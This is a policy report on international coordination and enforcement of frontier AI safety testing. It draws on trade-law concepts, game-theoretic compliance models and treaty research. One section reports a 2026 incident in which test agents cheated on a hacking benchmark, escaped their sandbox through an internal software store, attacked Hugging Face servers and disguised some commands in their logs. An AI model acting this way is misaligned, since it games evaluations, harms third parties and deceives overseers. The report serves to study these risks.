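# International Coordination and Enforcement of Safety Testing Standards for Frontier AI

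## Safety tests, standards and the vocabulary of trade agreements

International coordination of AI safety testing is the attempt by governments and AI companies to agree on how to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, whose results to trust, and what should happen when someone breaks the agreement. It dates from a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Most of what governments have agreed since is voluntary, and little of it covers what happens after a breach. Much of the vocabulary for AI testing agreements comes from trade officials, who have worked for much longer on the similar problem of how a country can know that a foreign car or medicine is safe without repeating every test itself.

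Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Governments at Bletchley similarly defined them as highly capable models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. In late 2026 the definition covers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but it may not in a year or two as more capable models appear.

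### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has dangerous capabilities, behaves unsafely, or has safeguards that a user can defeat. A model can do well on one of these counts and badly on another.

Evaluators test a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks by giving it hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses four levels from novice to expert. In 2023, the best models could complete tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. By 2025, AISI found, they had started to complete tasks that typically require ten years or more. AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used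 it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours with no human help.

The simulated network in that test had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting in attacks. AISI describes its findings as a lower bound on what the models can do, which seems fair. But the test doesn't show how the same models would perform against a real company with a security team, because an undefended network is an easier target.

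Chemical and biological misuse is harder to test directly, because a direct test would have people make a weapon with a model's help. Evaluators use questions and proxy tasks instead. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one recent set, DualChem, which the company Scale AI made with the US government's testing institute to help agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry.

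Autonomy tests measure how much a model can do alone. AISI tests models on simplified versions of two worrying activities, doing AI research that speeds up AI development and copying themselves onto other computers, and on the basic skills that both would need. On software tasks that take a person about an hour, the success rate in AISI's tests rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% about two years later. A model needs these skills before it can cause loss of control, in which it acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it, but having the skills does not mean it will do so.

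So evaluators also have to look at behaviour, for which the methods are weaker. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own), gives the example of an agent booking a flight. Older tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so it could pass despite making a serious mistake on the way, which an evaluator would find only by reading every step. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic made a related complaint about tests that send a model a single prompt and count refusals. Such tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, where a user can keep rephrasing a request until the model complies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* explains. In red-teaming, the usual way to test safeguards, researchers imitate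 such a user by trying to get past the refusals with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning.

### Who runs the tests, and at which stage

Most testing takes place inside the companies that build the models. Some also hire outside evaluation firms, but they can limit what those firms see or do without them, as AP points out.

Governments run the rest through testing institutes, of which the British and American ones matter most here. The US institute, a unit of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of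 its British counterpart's. In November 2026, AP found that it had no permanent leader and no longer published its research.

A government tester can bring national security expertise to an evaluation, which was one of AISI's arguments in 2024 for having state evaluators, but it does not necessarily have power over a release. The UK government said at the outset that its institute would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill.

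A model can be tested during training, before the company's own staff start using it, before public release, and after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluations in research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Testing after release is worthwhile because users find uses, and ways around safeguards, that nobody tried beforehand.

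Governments have concentrated on testing models just before release, which now looks too late for some risks. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not involve a public release. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (sealing a model off from other systems) alone, and that it should train frontier models without live internet access. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, goes further and lists controls on training and internal deployment among ten gaps in British arrangements.

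### Methods, thresholds and duties

People who call for AI "testing standards" may mean any of three things, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

A test method sets out which tasks to give a model, how much time and computing power to allow, and how to score the answers. A threshold adds a limit, for instance that a model which completes a given attack may not go on sale without certain safeguards. A legal duty requires someone to respect that limit and empowers a regulator or court to act if they don't. Two models have solved Zero Energy, but it is only a test method, so their success has no consequences under British law.

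Governments have made the most progress on methods. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of testing institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed its first best-practice guidance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, which settings and scoring rules make two evaluations comparable, how to draw out a model's best performance, and what logs to keep. The guidance is useful, but two governments could follow all of it and still disagree about whether a model should go on the market.

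Thresholds exist mainly in policies that companies write for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. In an earlier edition, METR found that every policy it studied used thresholds for capabilities such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, replicating autonomously or automating AI research. Companies can revise their own thresholds, and several have updated their policies.

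Legal duties are the rarest of the three, though the EU and California have some. In the UK, the Commons committee found no definition of acceptable risk and no statutory powers to obtain a model. AISI says it is not seeking to mandate requirements, only to develop good practice that might later inform formal standards. In American car safety, by contrast, one agency handles the method, the threshold and the duty. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars with crash-test dummies into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards.

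In World Trade Organization usage, a "standard" is voluntary and a mandatory rule about a product is a "technical regulation", as legalblog.ie's *Technical Barriers* explains. People in AI policy use "standard" for both, which can cause confusion.

The distinction determines what would count as a violation. If governments agree only on testing methods, a country breaks the agreement by testing badly, but not by letting a company release a dangerous model after a sound test.

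### One kettle, two countries

Trade officials have a set of terms for how one country comes to accept another's products. To illustrate these terms, suppose a manufacturer in country A makes an electric kettle and wants to sell it at home and in country B.

Conformity assessment is any procedure that checks whether a product, such as a kettle, or the firm that makes it meets a stated requirement. For example, a laboratory may boil the kettle, measure how hot the handle gets and how much current leaks into the casing, and compare the readings with the legal limits. Factory inspections and certification are also forms of conformity assessment. Accreditation is a separate body's formal finding that a laboratory is competent, based on an examination of its instruments, staff and procedures. It does not guarantee that any particular kettle meets the requirements.

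Harmonisation means that A and B adopt the same rule, such as a maximum temperature for the handle. The factory can then make one design instead of two, but it may still have to pay for two tests, because B can share A's limit without trusting A's laboratories.

Now suppose A requires a switch that cuts the power when a kettle boils dry, while B requires a fuse that melts. B grants equivalence if it accepts that A's rule achieves the same protection as its own, and A's kettles can then enter B without the fuse.

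Mutual recognition means that each country accepts the other's test results, certificates or rules in place of its own. In a limited version, country B keeps its own rule about kettle fuses but accepts a report from a laboratory in country A that tested the kettle against that rule. In a broader version, B accepts any kettle that meets A's rule. A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) is the treaty or arrangement that sets out what the parties recognise, whose results count and when either side may suspend it.

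Countries can use equivalence and mutual recognition without handing over their authority. Lang (2023), in *Regulatory “Reliance” in Global Trade Governance*, treats both as forms of "reliance", in which a regulator gives weight to a foreign assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. His main case is food. The United States admits meat only from countries whose safety systems it has found to give the same level of protection as its own, and it still reinspects shipments at the port.

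Reliance is also expensive to set up, because someone has to go and inspect what the other country does. In the 1980s, American equivalence findings rested mostly on visits to foreign plants, and the inspection service had officials stationed in only eight foreign jurisdictions. From the 1990s it examined whole systems instead (laws, inspection records, laboratories, sampling methods). Lang credits this change with helping it to rely on more countries.

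### What countries want from coordination

Governments have at least three reasons to coordinate the testing of frontier models, and the reasons do not always favour the same agreement.

One aim of coordinating safety tests is to avoid duplication. Developers offer the same model in many countries, and separate tests in each would take up their time and the scarce expertise of AI safety institutes. When the UK and the US agreed to work together on testing in 2024, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons welcomed the agreement because businesses faced complex and sometimes conflicting requirements across borders.

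Another aim is to stop countries from weakening their safety rules to compete. Testing delays releases, as OpenAI says of its own new requirements. A government that imposes the delay only on its own developers gives an advantage to developers elsewhere, so it may choose weaker rules than it would if developers everywhere had to follow them. The White House describes its AI policy in terms of continued American leadership.

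The remaining aim is protection from models built abroad. Britain has no major developer of its own but is exposed to the models American companies release. In October 2026 a minister announced that AISI had access to the latest models, after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new ones from British testers pending a US review. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the minister conceded that a country reliant on foreign technology must be realistic about how permanent any such access is.

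These aims can conflict. If countries recognise one another's tests without agreeing on how demanding the tests must be, they avoid a lot of duplicated work but give developers a reason to seek out the country with the most lenient tests. The other countries would then have less protection than before.

Trade agreements were designed mainly to reduce duplication and other obstacles to trade. The central treaty on product rules, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, covers all industrial and agricultural products (Article 1, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*). According to the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade*, it is meant to keep regulations, standards and conformity assessment from discriminating or creating unnecessary obstacles to trade. Members keep the right to protect health, safety and the environment, but the treaty does not require them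 to use it. A country that allows dangerous kettles onto its own market does not breach the treaty.

Newer agreements go further. According to Lang, deals such as the one between the EU and Japan bring regulators into regular contact, help them negotiate recognition and let them audit each other's systems. He also describes proposed clubs that would open trade in products, such as low-carbon steel, that meet a demanding common standard. Those clubs come closest to guarding against a race to weaken rules, though they were still emerging when he wrote.

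### From Bletchley to the Network

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The next day ten of those countries and the EU, without China, met leading AI companies and agreed to collaborate on testing new models, and the UK launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In April 2024 the UK and the US signed a memorandum under which their institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluations and run at least one joint test. That May, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and many of the published company policies follow from these commitments. The institutes then formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, chaired by the United States, which first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 (ANSI, *U.S. Launches International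 AI Safety Network with Global Partners*, 2024). The network was renamed in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

The Bletchley testing agreement, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), contains an early version of most of what governments have discussed since. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after deployment. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies as the sole judges of their models' safety. Governments also planned to share results with the countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely, and those countries remained responsible for protecting their citizens.

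That division of labour resembles mutual recognition, because the developer's home country oversees the tests and others use the results. But it lacks the threshold, the procedure for judging whether a tester is competent, and the shared standards that make mutual recognition work for products such as kettles. The participants left shared standards to be developed "in due course". Governments only "plan" to carry out nearly all of the commitments, often "where possible" or "as appropriate", and the statement sets no consequence for a government that carries out none of them.

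## When countries keep an agreement: incentives, detection and penalties

An agreement without penalties, like the Bletchley Declaration, can still work if nobody gains by breaking it. Drivers keep to their side of the road mainly because they don't want to crash, and most would do so without fines. The penalties an AI testing agreement needs therefore depend on what a country could gain by breaking it.

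### Matching and cheating

Political scientists speak of a coordination problem when each side wants to match what the other does. Suppose the testing institutes of countries A and B want to compare results, but each has its own format for recording tasks, settings and scores. The table below shows illustrative payoffs, with A's first in each cell and B's second.

| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
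|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's format** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's format** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each institute would prefer that the other switch, so they may argue for a long time about which format to adopt. But once both use A's format, B's payoff would fall from 2 to 1 if it went back to its own, and A's would fall from 3 to 0 if it abandoned the shared format. Neither has a reason to cheat, so the agreement needs no outside enforcement.

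In a cooperation problem, each side gains by cheating. Suppose A and B are home states, meaning each has legal authority over a frontier developer. Each developer's newest model has just failed a safety evaluation, and the two governments have agreed to delay such models until the developers fix them.

| | B delays | B allows release |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 2, 2 | −2, 5 |
| **A allows release** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

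If B delays, A gets 5 by allowing the release and 2 by delaying. If B allows its own release, A gets 0 by doing the same and −2 by delaying. A does better by cheating in either case, and so does B, so they end up with 0 each instead of the 2 each they would get if both delayed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the promise to delay doesn't change the payoffs that create it.

A single AI agreement can contain both problems. Two institutes that share a format may still differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. The one that makes fewer attempts will find fewer of them, which suits a government that wants its developer's model on the market early. Countries will therefore probably keep to a common format without enforcement, but honest testing may require it. This may partly explain why the Network has made more progress on methods than governments have on thresholds.

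### When complying pays

In the second table, a country always does better by cheating if the two countries face the choice only once. In practice, developers keep building new models, and a country that cheats on one may lose the other country's cooperation on the next. According to Dai, this repeated prisoner's dilemma has been the main influence on research about international institutions since the mid-1980s. In the repeated game, institutions help mostly by supplying information about who is complying.

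To work out when a country is better off complying, let c be the value it gets from cooperation in each period, compared with having no agreement. Cheating adds g in the period when it happens. The other side detects the cheating with probability p and, if it does, ends cooperation permanently. The country gives the next period a weight of δ (delta), so if δ is 0.9, a benefit next period counts for 90% of the same benefit now.

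A country that always complies gets c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1−δ). Call this V. A country that cheats once gets c + g now. With probability 1−p it gets away with it and can look forward to V from the next period, and with probability p it gets nothing more. Complying pays if

c + δV ≥ c + g + δ(1−p)V

which simplifies to g ≤ δpV. Putting c/(1−δ) back in place of V and dividing by c gives the compliance condition:

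**g/c ≤ δp/(1−δ)**

The left side is the temptation to cheat relative to the value of cooperation, and the right side is the largest such temptation at which a country still keeps the agreement. The condition is the same for a country that plans to cheat in every period until it gets caught.

| Weight on the next period (δ) | Chance of detection (p) | Largest g/c at which complying pays |
|---|---|---|
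| 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These values are also illustrations, not estimates for frontier AI. In the delayed-release example, c is 2 and g is 3, so g/c is 1.5. The agreement holds in the top row and fails in the other two. Better detection would make it hold in the middle row, where any p above about 0.17 is enough. In the bottom row, even certain detection would raise the limit only to 1, still below 1.5.

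The model overstates how well the agreement would hold in at least two ways. First, it assumes that a government will respond when it detects a breach, but the government may prefer to overlook the breach because ending cooperation hurts both sides. Second, it assumes there are no false alarms. Evidence about another country's AI testing will often be ambiguous, and few governments would permanently end a valuable agreement over one disputed result. They would probably choose a milder response, which would be a weaker deterrent.

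The temptation to cheat also grows with how much the agreement requires. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives an example in which two countries start with tariffs of 100% and the discount factor δ is 0.95. To support a 5% cut, each must threaten to suspend the deal for two periods after a breach. Larger cuts need longer suspensions, and even the threat of ending the deal forever supports a cut of only about 37%, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the treaty becomes more ambitious. By the same logic, an AI agreement that can delay a release by six months needs much stronger penalties than one that requires a week's notice.

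### Belief in a short race

If a government believes that frontier AI is a short race that one side will win decisively, that belief weakens any agreement, whether or not it is true.

Its most direct effect is to lower δ. If the agreement will be worth nothing once somebody has won, a government's effective δ is its ordinary δ multiplied by the chance that the race is still going on next period. For a government with a δ of 0.9 that sees a 45% chance of the race ending before then, the effective δ is about 0.5. With p at 0.5, the largest temptation that the agreement can withstand drops from 4.5 to 0.5, although detection is as good as before. If both sides know exactly when the race will end, neither has any reason to comply in the last period, because there is no later cooperation to lose. That removes the reason to comply in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every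 earlier period, so neither side has a reason to comply at any point.

The belief also raises g, because cheating might now win the whole race rather than just bring a few months of extra sales. A country that expects to win also has less reason to fear punishment, since the loser may no longer be able to impose any. Evidence of a breach would be of little use unless it arrived before the lead became decisive, so the speed of detection matters as well as its likelihood.

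Even a government that does not believe the race will be decisive has a reason to allow a release if it thinks its rival does believe this. In the release example, A gets −2 if it delays while B goes ahead, so A has a reason to go ahead if it expects B to.

A penalty on top of the lost cooperation can make up for some of this. If a detected cheater also suffers an immediate penalty F, the condition becomes g/c ≤ pF/c + δp/(1−δ). With δ and p both at 0.5 and a temptation g/c of 1.5, F has to be worth at least two periods of cooperation, or four if the penalty arrives one period late. Trade restrictions and limits on chip sales are the obvious candidates, but they may be hard to impose on a country that is ahead in AI.

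### Help or penalties

All this treats a breach as a calculated decision. Some scholars of treaties think that it rarely is.

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that governments generally try to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this with statistics, since it is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They base the assumption partly on the fact that governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests. Recalculating the pros and cons of every obligation also takes up scarce official time, and in a bureaucracy the person who wants to break a rule has to win the argument. They also think that officials feel bound by a promise, which seems right to me but is hard to measure.

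"On Compliance" (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) attributes most apparent breaches to ambiguous rules, lack of capacity, or the time that large changes take. The rules were ambiguous under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty before the WTO, which prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese imports, American trade lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their sales, and it was debatable whether this broke the rules. Lack of capacity affected reporting under the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after its signing, only about half the members had fully met their duty to report how much they used. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Rich countries can also struggle to enforce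 rules. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme managed to buy from suppliers in the United States and West Germany despite export controls.

Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Scholars with this view, whom critics call the managerial school, prefer clearer rules, better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about each country's actions. They also accept some non-compliance, much as the police tolerate drivers slightly above the speed limit. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that breached its missile defence treaty with the United States. The Americans kept the treaty in force and argued about the radar for years, until the Soviets admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. But the United States had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the outcome, which looks a lot like enforcement.

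Some of this fits AI testing well. The Bletchley commitments apply "where possible", so a signatory could dispute almost any claim that it had failed to meet them. A testing institute with a small budget could fail to evaluate a model in time without anyone intending to cheat.

Downs and colleagues, who belong to the rival enforcement school, accept that compliance is generally high but doubt that it means much. They compare treaties to a school orchestra's repertoire. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise mostly sign treaties they can keep. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it.

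By this measure, many successful treaties look shallow. The SALT II arms agreement of the 1970s allowed the superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%, roughly what both sides were planning. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention a starker case, in which members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Similarly, every party to an AI agreement could run the agreed tests on time and still miss the danger because the tests were inadequate.

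Both schools cite the treaties on oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. The managerial school credits the better rule. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right, since an inspector can see a tank much more easily than a discharge at sea, and detention made it expensive to be caught. For frontier AI, this example favours duties that an outsider can check, such as keeping complete test logs, over a general duty to release only safe models.

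The enforcement school's theory also fits some cases poorly. The START treaty cut the superpowers' nuclear warheads by about 40% with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. This is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to refute. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. These changes reduce g in the compliance condition. For example, a government would have little reason to cheat if it believed that releasing a model that had failed its tests would harm its own citizens first. A serious accident might persuade it of this, but nobody knows how to bring about that belief deliberately.

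Even if strong penalties work, governments rarely agree to them. Downs and colleagues suggest that this is because leaders expect to want an exception themselves one day. In trade, leaders set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can give in to a powerful industry during a recession. A home state that hopes its developers will lead in AI has a similar motive to keep penalties low. One possible answer is to admit only countries that will seldom need to cheat and hold them to a higher standard. This would be difficult for frontier AI, because an agreement that excludes a home state doesn't cover its developers' models.

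### What the statistics on treaties show

Case studies cannot show how common each pattern is, because each school can pick the cases that suit it. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, pooled the statistical evidence. They looked for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties between more than two countries. A team member told *Nautilus* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Of these, 82 reported results in enough detail to be combined, and the final analysis covered 53 treaties.

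Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the team found no measurable effect overall. This does not show that they all failed, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that some of these treaties may lack rigorous studies. Studies even associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase in child labour, and the GATT, a trade treaty, with a reduction.

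Among treaties outside trade and finance, the team also compared those with and without four kinds of mechanism: complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, which included measures such as financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was associated with greater effectiveness. This finding counts against the managerial school, which relies heavily on transparency. It is fairly unlikely to have come from searching the data for any pattern, because the review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement among the planned comparisons.

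The evidence is not quite strong enough to support Poirier and Hoffman's conclusion that future treaties outside trade and finance "are unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" without enforcement mechanisms. To compare outcomes as different as pollution and child labour, the team converted the results into Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error. A Z-statistic therefore depends on how much data a study had as well as on how large the effect was.

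Selection is the more serious problem, because countries choose which treaties and enforcement clauses to accept. If governments accept penalties mostly when they already intend to comply, enforcement will look more effective than it is. If they insist on penalties mostly where the temptation to cheat is strong, as Downs and colleagues would expect, enforcement will look less effective than it is. Statistical corrections exist, but Simmons calls them highly imperfect. Even so, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract countries already inclined to comply and also constrain them once they have joined.

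Koremenos (2014) finds that agreements with no written inducements to comply may still have enforcement power, because governments sometimes leave enforcement informal on purpose. Someone comparing treaty clauses would count such an agreement as unenforced, even if every member knew what would follow a breach.

The review gives negotiators a reason to include enforcement in an AI agreement, but only moderate confidence that it would work. The record of trade treaties may not apply well to AI, because retaliation is easier in trade. A country can respond to a breach by raising its own tariffs, which hurts the violator's exporters. If it responded to an unsafe AI release by allowing one of its own, it would add to the danger the agreement was meant to reduce.

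## How developing frontier AI differs from selling goods

Product-safety rules in trade mostly apply when a product goes on sale or crosses a border. A customs officer can hold a shipment of kettles, send one to a laboratory and turn the rest back if it fails. Governments have no equally convenient moment to intervene with frontier AI, which also differs from ordinary goods in other ways that affect what an agreement should cover.

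### Harm before release

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during OpenAI's tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents mainly responsible ran on an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI was testing it on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI used weaker safeguards than it puts on its public products because it wanted to learn what the model could do.

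No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they could install software from an internal store called Artifactory, and they found ways to use it as a message board and a route to the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents used previously unreported software flaws and login details that users had left exposed online to run their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, and they took a limited amount of private data.

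The attack did not raise the agents' scores. They had already worked out how to produce the codes, but wrongly believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the messages and internet use in late May, but the people who responded to an outage in early July did not realise what was happening. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

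A rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would have missed all of this. An agreement would have to cover training and testing inside the company and require developers to report serious incidents there. It would also need to set conditions for the tests. Testing dangerous abilities with the safeguards turned down is hazardous, so a government that asks developers to do it should say how well they must isolate the model first.

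The incident also makes it harder to rely on test logs, even though outsiders can check them. Agents disguised one command as another at some point in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The changes were small, and the figure is uncertain because the team spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and worked under terms that let the company redact non-public information. Still, an inspector would want logs from a system that the model under test cannot alter.

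Companies also let outside partners use some models before public release. Anthropic's partners, for example, were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the public could use it. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos caused the rise. Finding flaws to fix them is a good use of a model, but partners could also misuse one, and an agreement that counts only public availability as release would not cover such misuse before public release.

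### Changes after the test

A kettle sold in a shop is the same as the one tested in the laboratory, but the frontier AI system people use may differ from the one tested. The system combines a trained model with tools, safeguards and settings, and the developer can change any of these after a test.

Testing a model without the guardrails used in public products can make it look less safe than it is in real use. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This is the company's own claim about a hypothetical case, but a model with monitoring is plausibly safer than the same model without it.

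A model can also look safer in a test than in real use if the test uses less reasoning effort, meaning computation spent working through a problem. The agents behind the attack used very large amounts of reasoning effort, and some tried riskier strategies as they used more. An evaluator who had tested the same model at a low setting might have seen nothing worrying. Customers can also change a model. Meltzer (2023) points out in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* that developers often sell access through interfaces that let buyers train the model further for a particular use.

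A test report has to state the version, tools, safeguards and effort level it covers, and the agreement has to specify which changes require a new test. Testing institutes will never catch up if every change requires one, but if only a new model does, a developer can pass with strong safeguards and loosen them the following week. A reasonable rule would require a new test when a change could add a dangerous ability or weaken a safeguard on which the earlier result depended. However, the developer will often be the only one who knows about the change.

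### Copies and recalls

A regulator who finds a fault in a kettle can stop the factory and recall the kettles already sold. Copying an AI model only requires copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which costs almost nothing. A developer that keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet can withdraw a dangerous model faster than any manufacturer could recall a kettle. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, run it in private and try to remove its safeguards, and no government could get all the copies back.

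Open-weight models, whose weights are published, are not far behind the best closed models. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model lagged the frontier by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For this estimate, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up once its score was statistically hard to tell apart from the closed model's. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

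The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train their models on, and leading companies do not always release their best closed models. The index measures general ability, so the lag in a particular dangerous ability, such as helping with a biological weapon, could be longer or shorter.

Suppose an agreement keeps a closed model with dangerous cyber abilities behind strict safeguards, but open-weight developers stay outside it. On these figures, a comparable model might be free to download within about half a year. Defenders could use that time to repair software, but after that the safeguards would protect against very little. For open-weight models, almost all enforcement has to happen before publication, because suspending a certificate afterwards doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

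### Harm outside the importing country

Trade rules can largely leave safety to the importing country, because a faulty kettle starts fires in the country that admits it. But an AI model can harm organizations that are not its customers, as one did when it attacked Hugging Face. A country that bans a foreign model can therefore still suffer an attack by someone who uses the model elsewhere.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), by a group led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, similarly argues that individual countries struggle to constrain AI and that none can remain unaffected by it. Some of its evidence is only loosely related to frontier models. For example, it cites 11,079 cyber incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded in the year to June 2024, 322 of which affected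 several member states. That count includes attacks of all kinds, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

The home state controls the testing but bears only part of the harm. This makes it more tempted to cheat on an agreement, because it gets the benefit of an early release while other countries share the risk. If only importing countries can see test results or complain about a breach, many of the countries at risk will have no say. Any country that a model could plausibly harm should have those rights.

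### Two rival home states

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. But the highest-scoring open-weight models in its data come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

An agreement between the United States and its allies could therefore cover all the leading models and still give only temporary protection, because, judging by past releases, a Chinese model of similar ability would appear outside the agreement within about seven months. The gap is small enough for China to hope to close it and for American officials to fear that a delay would help China do so, which makes the delayed-release problem especially hard to solve between these two countries. A kettle safety agreement can survive the loss of one of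 many exporting countries because the other members can buy kettles elsewhere, but if China or the United States left an AI agreement, the other members would lose their influence over a large share of the most capable models.

Recognizing each other's tests would also require unusual trust. The results of a cyber evaluation may indicate what a government could do with the model, so either country might want to keep them from the other. The World Internet Conference group adds that export controls and a zero-sum mindset are already making cooperation harder. This is close to the Chinese government's own complaint, but the effect is probably real whoever is to blame.

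### Seven weeks at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the same index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days, according to Epoch AI. These figures slightly exaggerate the turnover because Epoch counts even a tiny increase in the estimated score as a change of leader. A model that loses the lead also stays in use, so its test results remain relevant.

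Even so, the pace is a problem for any procedure that handles one model at a time. AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy test, long enough for about three models to take the lead in turn. If a dispute panel needed a year to decide whether a country had tested a model properly, about seven newer models would have taken the lead in the meantime.

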